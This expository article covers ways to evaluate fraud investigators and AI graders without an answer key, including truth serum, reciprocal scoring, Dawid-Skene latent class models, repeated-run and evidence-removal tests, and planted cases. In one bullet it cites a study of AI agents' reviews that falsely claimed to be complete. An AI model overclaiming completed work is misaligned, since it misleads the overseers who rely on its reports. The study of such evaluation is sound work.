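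This objection affects how to read the results for AI models. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 750 script concordance items from ten sources and compared models with 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior doctors. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the later published version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the ten models at 67.8%, while GPT-4o scored 63.9% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior doctors. They also chose −2 and +2 too often, especially the models trained to reason at length.

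The researchers call this overconfidence, and it may well be. But the scoring method penalises anyone who favours the ends of the scale, so some of the gap between models and doctors could come from differences in how they use the scale. Rescoring the answers as "less likely", "no effect" or "more likely" would help to show how much. All of these models are also much less capable than current ones.

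A high score would show only that someone thinks like the panel. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard. *ER-Reason* (2025), another test for AI models, doesn't even preserve the spread of expert opinion. Two emergency doctors annotated each case, a third settled their disagreements, and the result became the "ground truth".

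### Why probabilities normally need outcomes

If investigators report probabilities, the obvious way to score them is with a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. An investigator who gives fraud a probability of 44% scores (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31 if the user is a fraudster and 0.44² = 0.19 if not.

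An investigator who believes 44% and reports it expects a score of 0.44 × 0.31 + 0.56 × 0.19, or about 0.25. Reporting 80% to sound decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.38. Proper rules are also useful when nobody yet knows how the company will use the verdict. As Moon notes, they amount to a mixture of scores at many thresholds, so they reward a probability that would be a good basis for a warning as well as for a police referral.

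However, the grader can't calculate a Brier score without knowing whether the user was a fraudster. Knowing the answer in one case wouldn't be enough either. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *Collective Revelation* describes how to work around the problem by having people predict one another's answers and scoring those predictions instead of the outcome.

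### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. The main part of the score is:

information score = log(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted)

The predicted share is an average over all respondents (a geometric mean). A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

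Suppose 60% of reviewers say the phishing user is a fraudster and 40% say the user is a tester, but on average they predicted a split of 75% to 25%. Anyone who said "fraudster" scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22, and anyone who said "tester" scores log(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than reviewers predicted.

The method rewards surprisingly common answers because people tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. A reviewer who suspects fraud will expect more colleagues to suspect it than a reviewer who doesn't would. Each reviewer should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so to score best. The proof assumes that respondents start from the same background beliefs and use Bayes' rule to draw conclusions from their own opinions, which real reviewers may not do.

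The method has nevertheless worked in experiments. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) reports surveys that asked people which brands and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But respondents know whether they recognise a brand, whereas reviewers don't know whether a user is a fraudster and can give an honest verdict that is wrong.

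MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the later applications. It also lists a 2017 paper in which Prelec and two colleagues go further and treat the surprisingly popular answer as most likely to be true.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good track records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median probability. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and judge well should do the same, since the truth is the most obvious target for both groups.

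Their first study tested this on questions whose answers soon became known, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June 2021. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. One group could win money for good Brier scores, another for matching a panel of highly accurate "superforecasters" (reciprocal scoring), and the third by lottery. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The Brier group did slightly better on a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates. Reciprocal scoring can evidently motivate people about as well as real outcomes do, at least when they trust the panel.

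It also gives people reasons to misreport. A reviewer who thinks colleagues are too suspicious of foreign names will score better by judging as they do, and so will a reviewer who ignores a clue that the others will miss. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve the second problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the clue, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But in a team of five, a more realistic size for reviewing one account, the chance is 59%.

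People can also coordinate on a lazy answer. If everyone expects the others to put fraud at 50% without opening the file, anyone who answers 50% wins the prize. Karger and colleagues suggest including people who are known to work hard and requiring everyone to contribute to a shared discussion. In their second study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a later survey admitted they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though the differences were small on average.

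That study used two teams of about a dozen expert forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign of quality, and some later research did support parts of the ranking. But the forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could later be checked. In August 2020 their median forecast for that year was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. A forecaster who predicted 379,000 would have been almost exactly right but would probably have earned less for it.

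### What each method rewards when the panel is wrong

Suppose the phishing user really was an honest tester. In a panel of 20 experts, 15 say "fraud" and 5 say "testing". On average, they predicted that 90% would say "fraud", and their median probability of fraud is 80%. One investigator also says "fraud" and estimates an 80% probability of fraud. Another says "testing" and estimates a 30% probability of fraud.

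| Method | Agrees with the panel | Dissents | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.09 | Dissenter |
| Panel credit, as in script concordance | 1 | 0.33 | Conformist |
| Reciprocal scoring, squared distance from the median (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 | Conformist |
| Truth serum, information score | −0.18 | 0.92 | Dissenter |

If the user were a fraudster instead, the Brier scores would change to 0.04 and 0.49, and the conformist would win. The other three rows would stay the same because those methods never use the truth.

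Panel credit and reciprocal scoring give dissenters a low mark whether they are right or wrong. The truth serum can favour a correct minority, sometimes for good reason. For example, five of the experts may have run phishing tests and know that the recipients often include contractors. They also know that most people are unaware of this, so they predict that the majority will say "fraud". But the truth serum would reward the five just as well if they shared a mistaken theory that had become popular without anyone noticing. And if nobody on the panel knows that test lists can include contractors, no method of combining the panel's answers will reveal the error. Graders should read the dissenters' reasons as well as count their votes.

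They can also challenge the panel with new evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes panels of AI models that answered medical questions with known answers. After a panel had agreed, its models were shown evidence against their answer and told to change it only if the evidence warranted doing so. Panels that were right changed their answer 3.3% to 5.5% of the time, and panels that were wrong did so 14.0% to 26.5% of the time. The instruction alone had no effect, so the models were responding to the evidence. A panel's answer is worth rechecking if the panel changes it, but roughly three-quarters or more of the wrong panels kept theirs.

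## Can error rates be estimated without an answer key?

The pattern of agreement among a panel's members contains some information about how often each of them is wrong, even though the whole panel can agree on a wrong answer. Medical researchers use this kind of information to estimate the error rates of diagnostic tests when nobody can be sure which patients have a disease. Their methods, called latent class models, treat the truth about each case as a hidden (latent) class, such as malicious or harmless.

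A simpler approach is to treat the most senior person's verdicts as the truth. In a 1988 review of such methods, Walter and Irwig warn that this biases everyone else's estimated error rates. If the senior reviewer is wrong about 20% of accounts, an AI investigator that made no mistakes would seem to be wrong about 20% of them.

### Working backwards from agreement

Suppose three investigators review the same 1,000 accounts without talking to each other. Of these accounts, 30% are malicious. Each investigator catches 80% of the malicious users and wrongly accuses 20% of the harmless ones. The evaluator knows none of this and sees only the verdicts:

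| Investigators who say "malicious" | Accounts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 159 |
| 2 | 182 |
| 1 | 298 |
| 0 | 361 |

Each investigator says "malicious" for 38% of accounts (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). If their verdicts were unrelated, any two of them would both say it for 14.4% of accounts (0.38²), but in fact they do so for 22%. The difference, 0.0756, is the covariance of their verdicts. If the investigators agree only because they are responding to the same hidden fact, then:

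covariance = share malicious × share harmless × gap²

The gap is the share of malicious users an investigator catches minus the share of harmless users they accuse. Here it is 0.6, so the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.0756. An evaluator who knew that 30% of accounts were malicious could recover the gap by dividing 0.0756 by 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) and taking the square root.

Usually nobody knows the share of malicious accounts, which is why the third investigator is needed. All three say "malicious" for 15.92% of accounts, and the evaluator can use this to calculate a three-way version of the covariance:

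0.1592 − 3 × 0.38 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.38³ = 0.0181

Under the same assumption, this equals the ordinary covariance times (1 − 2 × share malicious) times the gap. Dividing 0.0181 by 0.0756 gives 0.24 for the last two factors together. A little algebra then gives the gap:

gap² = 0.24² + 4 × 0.0756 = 0.36

The gap is therefore 0.6. This means 1 − 2 × share malicious is 0.24 ÷ 0.6 = 0.4, so 30% of accounts are malicious. The rate of false accusations is 0.38 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the share of malicious users caught is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The evaluator has recovered all the hidden numbers without knowing which accounts are malicious.

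Even when the assumption holds, the table would look the same if 70% of accounts were malicious and the investigators caught 20% of them while accusing 80% of the harmless ones. The evaluator has to rule this out by assuming that the investigators do better than chance.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Real investigators differ in accuracy, and they may have more than two verdicts to choose from. The standard way to deal with this comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were interested in mistakes in patients' records. Applied to user accounts, it has four steps:

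1. Guess how likely each account is to be malicious. A common starting guess is the share of investigators who said so.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate how often each investigator catches malicious users and accuses harmless ones.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability for each account. Investigators who now look more accurate count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

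For the 1,000 accounts above, the first round produces estimates that each investigator catches 72% of malicious users and accuses 17% of harmless ones. Further rounds move these estimates towards the true 80% and 20%, in a procedure Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". The procedure also estimates the probability that each account is malicious, which is 63% if two of the three investigators say "malicious" and 10% if only one does.

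Dawid-Skene should beat a majority vote when some investigators are much better than others and their mistakes are independent. It was little help with the panel of nine AI models that Kohli studied, whose errors were strongly correlated. On the main test, a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.7%. On three other tests, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

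### Two investigators and two groups of accounts

Two investigators' verdicts on one group of accounts aren't enough to estimate their error rates. The verdicts give three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of malicious accounts and two error rates for each investigator. One solution is to add some known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which had only two AI models classifying code comments, used 400 human labels to anchor its estimates.

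Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, show how to estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the disease. They apply both tests to two groups in which the disease is not equally common. One group alone gives three independent numbers for five unknowns: each test's false positive and false negative rates, and the share of people with the disease. The second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own share of diseased people, making six numbers for six unknowns. The method works only if each test has the same error rates in both groups and the two tests' errors are independent of each other.

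Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study at the sanatorium had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates.

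This is encouraging, but it checks only how many cases the tests missed, not how many healthy people they wrongly identified as cases. Hui and Walter also write that independence is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and two skin tests on the arm don't fit that description well.

A company could use the same design by having two investigators each review one batch of accounts flagged by software and another chosen at random. But fraudsters whom the software missed are probably harder for investigators to spot too. Suppose that half of the flagged accounts and 10% of the random ones are malicious. Both investigators accuse 20% of harmless users, and they catch 80% of fraudsters in the flagged batch but only 60% in the random one. The method would estimate that they catch 82% of fraudsters in both batches and that only 4% of the random accounts are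 malicious, which is less than half the true share.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes how researchers also applied the Hui-Walter method to criminal trials. The data covered 411 American trials from the 1950s, split into burglary and car theft cases, in which the judge reported what verdict they would have given without the jury. By the resulting estimates, juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and judges would have convicted none of the innocent. But the estimate for judges had a standard error of 40 percentage points, which makes it almost uninformative.

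Spencer's own study of 271 later trials used a different latent class model that included ratings of how strong the evidence was. Spencer estimated that judges would have convicted 37% of innocent defendants and that juries convicted 25%. The cases were not a random sample, and Spencer warns against generalising from them.

It's also unclear what "innocent" means in these estimates. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, the correct verdict is "guilty" judged by what happened and "not guilty" judged by what the evidence established. An evaluator can't determine from the statistical model which of these two standards its hidden classes reflect.

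### How shared mistakes flatter investigators

The same ambiguity is more serious when investigators judge intent. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 accounts belong to people with foreign names, and that these names are unrelated to fraud. Each investigator accuses 80% of the people with foreign names and 20% of everyone else. The table of verdicts would be identical to the one above, and the evaluator would again conclude that the investigators catch 80% of malicious users, even though they would do no better than chance.

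More often, investigators share some mistakes but are right about much else. If the original three all trusted the same misleading clue, for example, their shared mistakes might add 0.03 to the covariance of every pair, raising it to 0.1056. An evaluator who knows that 30% of accounts are malicious would then calculate a gap of √(0.1056 ÷ 0.21), or about 0.71, instead of 0.6. The evaluator would conclude that the investigators catch 88% of malicious accounts and accuse 17% of harmless ones, though their real rates are still 80% and 20%.

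If the evaluator also has to estimate the share of malicious accounts, the result depends on how often all three make the same mistake. In the simplest case, where the three-way covariance stays the same, the estimated gap is 0.67 and the estimated share of malicious accounts is 37%.

Spencer, drawing on earlier work by John Uebersax, explains why such estimates tend to understate the true error rates. The hidden classes in the model are in effect whichever ones best account for the raters' agreement, and these may not be the classes the evaluator cares about. If the raters do better than chance and their error rates don't vary from case to case within a class, the estimated error rates can't be higher than the true ones, apart from sampling error. If error rates do vary, for instance with the strength of the evidence, the estimates can be too high or too low.

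Spencer gives two examples in which the truth was available. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests, and researchers compared the model's estimates with the results of a much more reliable test.

| | False alarms, actual | False alarms, estimated | Cases missed, actual | Cases missed, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 40% | 13% | 34% | 16% |
| Test 2 | 36% | 13% | 38% | 24% |
| Test 3 | 54% | 31% | 25% | 10% |

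In the other example, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade, then checked the university's records. For one of the questions, 26% of those with a bad grade denied it, but the model's estimate was 2%. Presumably a graduate who hides or has forgotten a bad grade gives the same false answer each time, and the model counts the consistent answers as true. In the same way, a fraudster with a good cover story could mislead both a panel of investigators and anyone who estimates the panel's accuracy.

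### Checking for shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can't be detected from the verdicts of only three investigators. Three sets of yes-or-no verdicts give seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns. In the example with an estimated gap of 0.67, the model therefore fits the verdicts perfectly, even though its estimates are wrong.

A fourth investigator makes it possible to check the model's fit, but the checks are poor at identifying which investigators share mistakes. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 sets of results from four medical tests, two of which shared mistakes about patients with the disease. A model that assumed independent mistakes overstated the share of these patients that the two tests caught, typically by 9 percentage points and sometimes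 by 40. A common check of the model's fit detected a problem 74% of the time, but it correctly identified the two tests that shared mistakes only 12% of the time and wrongly identified the two independent ones 65% of the time.

The statistical model tends to fit the pair of investigators who agree most and fit the others less well. If two of a company's four investigators rely on the same AI model, the evaluator may therefore trust those two and suspect the two who worked independently.

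It is safer to find out whether the investigators used the same AI model, read the same summary or had the same training. In a later simulation, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that allowing for shared mistakes improved the estimates substantially when they specified in the statistical model which tests shared them. When the model had to infer this from the data, it worked for simple patterns but often failed to converge on an answer for complicated ones.

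Giving investigators different evidence should also reduce shared mistakes. In the phishing case, one could read the messages while another saw only the payment and the recipient list. Each would probably be less accurate than if both had seen everything, but their agreement would be more informative.

The evaluator can also report how much the estimate depends on the assumption that investigators share no mistakes. If 30% of accounts are malicious and the covariance is 0.0756, the investigators catch 80% of malicious users under that assumption. If shared mistakes account for 0.03 of the covariance, they catch 71% and accuse 24% of harmless users. Publishing this range would be more honest than publishing 80% alone.

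A few known answers also help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using them to correct every AI grader's scores usually worked better than using them to choose the most accurate graders.

*AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method for combining AI graders, proves that if the hidden quality is a matter of degree, Dawid-Skene has an error that adding cases can't eliminate. Intent can be a matter of degree. For example, someone who half means a threat doesn't fit neatly into either "malicious" or "harmless".

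### Showing an investigator the same case twice

Evaluators can also test a single investigator by checking whether the investigator's verdicts are consistent. The simplest test is to present the same account twice. If the investigator says "fraud" once and "authorised testing" the other time, at least one verdict is wrong, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which.

The share of repeated pairs that conflict gives a minimum error rate. If 20% conflict, at least 10% of all the verdicts are wrong, because each conflicting pair contains at least one mistake. The true error rate could be far higher, since an investigator who makes the same mistake both times produces no conflict. An indeterminate verdict followed by a definite one shows that the investigator's threshold is unstable, though it doesn't count as a conflict.

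People may remember a case, so the evaluator has to disguise it or wait. AI models are easier to test because each run can start afresh. Recent results come mostly from models acting as graders:

- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times over, on the setting that should vary least. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 80% of prompts. Across all prompts, 6.4% of pairs of runs conflicted, so at least 3.2% of the verdicts were wrong if each prompt had one right verdict.
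- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge eight times whether each of 774 incomplete reviews had admitted to being incomplete. It was unanimous on 91% of them. Most of the other cases turned on whether a review had falsely claimed to be complete or merely failed to mention the gap.
- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs.

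Repeating a run and taking the majority removes random variation. It does nothing about a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

The evaluator can also change the order of the evidence. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI models decided legal disputes, and swapping the order of the two parties and their arguments reversed between 11% and 58% of the conclusions, depending on the model. Some of these reversals will have been due to random variation.

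*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It places one important piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and fills the other places with the same neutral material in the same order. Any systematic change in the model's stated probability must come from the position of the evidence. An evaluator could do the same with the recipient list in the phishing case.

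Another test changes a name or some other detail that should be irrelevant. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 AI models short cases from ten fields, including criminal sentencing and content moderation. Altering a person's name or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions, altering a source's credentials changed 5.8%, and rewording a statistic (for example, from "95% survived" to "5% died") changed 5.0%.

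Basu and Chakraborty's own control test casts doubt on their conclusion that credentials and wording are a much bigger problem than names. When they changed only the punctuation or replaced one word with a synonym, about 5% of decisions changed. On average, swapping names changed fewer decisions than this, and swapping credentials changed hardly more.

Credentials did change 23% of decisions in finance, but those changes may not have been mistakes. One of the swaps replaced a leading bank's top analyst with an amateur investor's blog, and a careful investigator should consider who a source is. An evaluator has to be sure that the altered detail is irrelevant before calling a changed verdict an error. Changing a user's nationality, for example, is a clean test only if nothing else in the file, such as a claim to work for a foreign government, makes nationality relevant.

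Basu and Chakraborty also had the models extract a fixed list of facts, from which a program made the decision. This made seven of nine models more consistent, though GPT-5.2 became less so. Greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because a program that ignores names will never change its decision because of one, even though its rule may be bad.

Clear rules seem to help models ignore irrelevant details. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models applied written rules to cases that sometimes included an emotional story, and the story made almost no difference. Investigators of intent rarely have rules that settle the case, so their verdicts may be easier to sway. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports evidence that more capable models may reach less stable conclusions when someone frames the same data analysis in different but reasonable ways.

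### Removing what should matter

An investigator who ignored the file would pass every test described so far, so the evaluator also needs to remove a decisive fact and check that the verdict changes.

In the phishing case, the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule put the probability of fraud at 44%. Without the recipient list, the same calculation gives 7%, because the user's claim and the company card both favour authorised testing. An investigator who gave 44% with the list should give a much lower figure without it. If they don't, either they weren't using the list or they think it is weak evidence, and the evaluator can ask them which is true.

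*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeats this test several times on the same case. An AI model judges a claim and cites the sentences that support its verdict. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, then delete whatever the model cites next. Once the supporting sentences are gone, the model should answer that there is not enough information, but models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none.

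The claims were about public facts, such as where the band Queen formed, so the models could have learned the answers in training. Their training data is unlikely to show whether a private user is a fraudster. If an AI investigator keeps its verdict after the evaluator removes the evidence for it, the investigator more likely relied on a general impression. The evaluator should first check that the file contains no other good evidence for the verdict, since Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence can remain in their data.

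The removal test is best combined with one in which the verdict should stay the same, because an investigator who changes the verdict after every edit would pass the removal test alone. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies both tests to an AI agent. The agent kept its answer 92% of the time when the researchers reworded the evidence without changing its meaning. In one removal test, they deleted the passage giving the birthplace of a museum's founder, and the agent correctly replied that the evidence identified her but didn't establish where she was born.

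### Probabilities that contradict each other

Investigators who report probabilities can contradict themselves within a single case. For example, an investigator might say there is a 60% chance that the phishing user is a fraudster and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that the user is not. These add up to 115%, when they should add up to 100%.

Philosophers and statisticians illustrate the problem with a set of bets called a Dutch book. Someone who believed both figures should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the user is a fraudster, and 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the user isn't. They would spend $1.15 and get back $1 either way.

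The investigator could also have been more accurate, whatever the truth was, by lowering the probability of fraud from 60% to 52.5% and the probability of innocence from 55% to 47.5%. The sum of the squared errors would then fall from 0.463 to 0.451 if the user is a fraudster, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if the user is innocent. An evaluator can therefore be certain that the original probabilities were less accurate than they could have been, even without knowing whether the user is a fraudster.

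People make such mistakes too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, many people thought that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses the experiment to illustrate how researchers can find errors in a person's judgments by comparing them with each other instead of with an answer key. In the British tribe experiment, some trained analysts also reached conclusions that contradicted their own ratings.

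*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested AI models automatically for such contradictions, for example by comparing a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for forecasts about the stock market and measured how much a trader could earn from the contradictions among them. It found that contradictions were common and often large.

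However, an investigator can give coherent probabilities without examining the accounts. Putting fraud at 99% and innocence at 1% for every account is coherent, and so is always answering 50% and 50%. An AI agent could also calculate the second figure by subtracting the first from 100, so the evaluator should ask for the two in separate runs.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines two of these ideas in one number. Good judges should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when they meet it again. The index is:

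CWS = discrimination between cases ÷ inconsistency within cases

Discrimination is usually the variance of an investigator's average ratings for the cases, multiplied by the number of times they rated each case. Inconsistency is the average variance of their repeated ratings of the same case. In the table, three investigators each rate three accounts twice, giving the probability of fraud as a percentage.

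| | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80, 90 | 40, 50 | 10, 20 | 2,467 | 50 | 49 |
| Erratic | 90, 50 | 60, 20 | 40, 0 | 1,267 | 800 | 1.6 |
| Judges by username | 10, 11 | 90, 91 | 50, 51 | 3,200 | 0.5 | 6,400 |

The index correctly ranks the careful investigator above the erratic one. But the investigator who rates people by the first letter of their username scores highest by far. The main objection to the index is that a consistent method scores well even if it has no basis. Its inventors accept that a high score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

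Experiments on tasks with right answers moderately support the index. The ranking by CWS had a correlation with the ranking by accuracy of 0.46 among 20 students doing difficult mental arithmetic and 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. Ranking the golfers by how close they came to the group's average gave a higher correlation, 0.89, probably because they were all competent and aiming at the same thing.

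The results were worse for a task closer to investigation. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher. An index of expert judgment should have some success at distinguishing pilots from geography students, even though experience isn't the same as expertise.

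An evaluator can still use a low score to identify investigators whose verdicts are too erratic to rely on. To catch the investigator who judges by username, the evaluator can change the username and, separately, remove the recipient list. Only the second change should affect the verdict.

An investigator who uses the right evidence but gives it the wrong weight is much harder to catch. Two investigators of the phishing account may reach opposite verdicts because one thinks 5% of honest testers write to outside addresses and the other thinks 1% do. Each can still give the same answer every time, ignore the user's name, respond when the list is removed and report probabilities that add up to 100%.

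## What do planted cases with known answers reveal?

Planted cases can expose investigators who pass every consistency check but weigh the evidence wrongly. The tester builds a case whose answer they know, slips it in among real ones and scores the investigator's verdict. With enough planted cases, the tester can estimate how often the investigator catches guilty people and how often they accuse innocent ones. Benchmarks such as MIRAGE also have known answers, but their cases aren't hidden among real ones.

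### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way while they work. A computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. This method, threat image projection, gives each screener a hit rate, which is the share of planted weapons they spot. EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The average hit rate was 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

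Real weapons are probably harder to spot than planted ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's planted images, and they judged about 34% of such images unrealistic. In some, the weapon lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. In others, it was in an implausible place, such as on top of a small purse. The problem was mostly with trays of loose items, where 65% of images looked unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags. Screeners who do well on planted images also tend to do well on a separate certification test, so hit rates seem more useful for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

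The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks its screeners' hit rates every month. It also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items about 6,500 times a year, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). These covert tests are more realistic, but TSA keeps the results secret. GAO also found that airports were not sending TSA complete results from the planted images, which limited the results' use for training. TSA has since fixed this.

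### Planted evidence in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began disguising some tests as real cases in 2015. Quality staff, who work separately from the analysts, invent cases and submit them through the police property room under the names of real officers. The evidence includes blood with a known alcohol level, drugs the police were going to destroy, and tools with a staff member's fingerprints on them. In 2018 the laboratory aimed for planted cases to equal about 5% of each section's work.

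By the end of that year, analysts had completed 901 planted cases, and the laboratory rated every result satisfactory. Analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. One examiner correctly suspected a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. Analysts who spot a planted case receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay $1. This scheme helps the quality staff learn what gave a case away, but it also encourages analysts to look for tests.

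Laboratories seem to make more errors when they don't know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received some samples openly as tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories produced more false negatives and more false positives on the disguised samples.

The perfect record in Houston also depends on what counts as an error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 planted cases in which examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun.

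| Examiners' finding | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 267 | 37 |
| Inconclusive | 119 | 106 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The examiners never gave a wrong answer, but their findings were inconclusive in 43% of these comparisons. (Neuman and colleagues report 40% because they also count 29 items that were unfit for comparison.) The laboratory treats an inconclusive finding as satisfactory if the marks are poor enough to justify it. It deliberately chose difficult evidence, so examiners may reach fewer inconclusive findings in ordinary cases.

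Planted cases show how strongly an inconclusive finding counts as evidence. Examiners called 74% of the pairs from different guns inconclusive and 31% of the pairs from the same gun, so on similar evidence an inconclusive finding favours "different guns" by 2.4 to 1. A company could measure this for its reviewers' indeterminate verdicts by planting accounts run by fraudsters and honest testers.

The absence of wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks. If examiners wrongly matched 2% of pairs from different guns, they would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 143 such comparisons. Many of the comparisons came from the same few cases, which adds to the uncertainty.

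### People miss what they rarely see

The number of planted cases can affect how well people search. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The effect was even larger in a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, where players looking for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most such misses to drifting attention.

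A tester who plants many guilty cases measures how people investigate when guilt is common, and will probably overestimate the share of guilty people that investigators catch in their ordinary work.

Planted cases can also make people better at the real task, but perhaps only at the part the planted cases resemble. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a rare T or O among similar letters. They then added trials that always contained a target and told people afterwards where it was. When all these trials contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Reviewers who often see planted phishing cases might likewise become good at noticing phishing but stay poor at noticing other frauds.

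Greater alertness can also lead to more false accusations. In a simulation of breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets helped people find more of them but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%. False alarms stayed rare in the letter experiments, so this effect may depend on how hard the task is.

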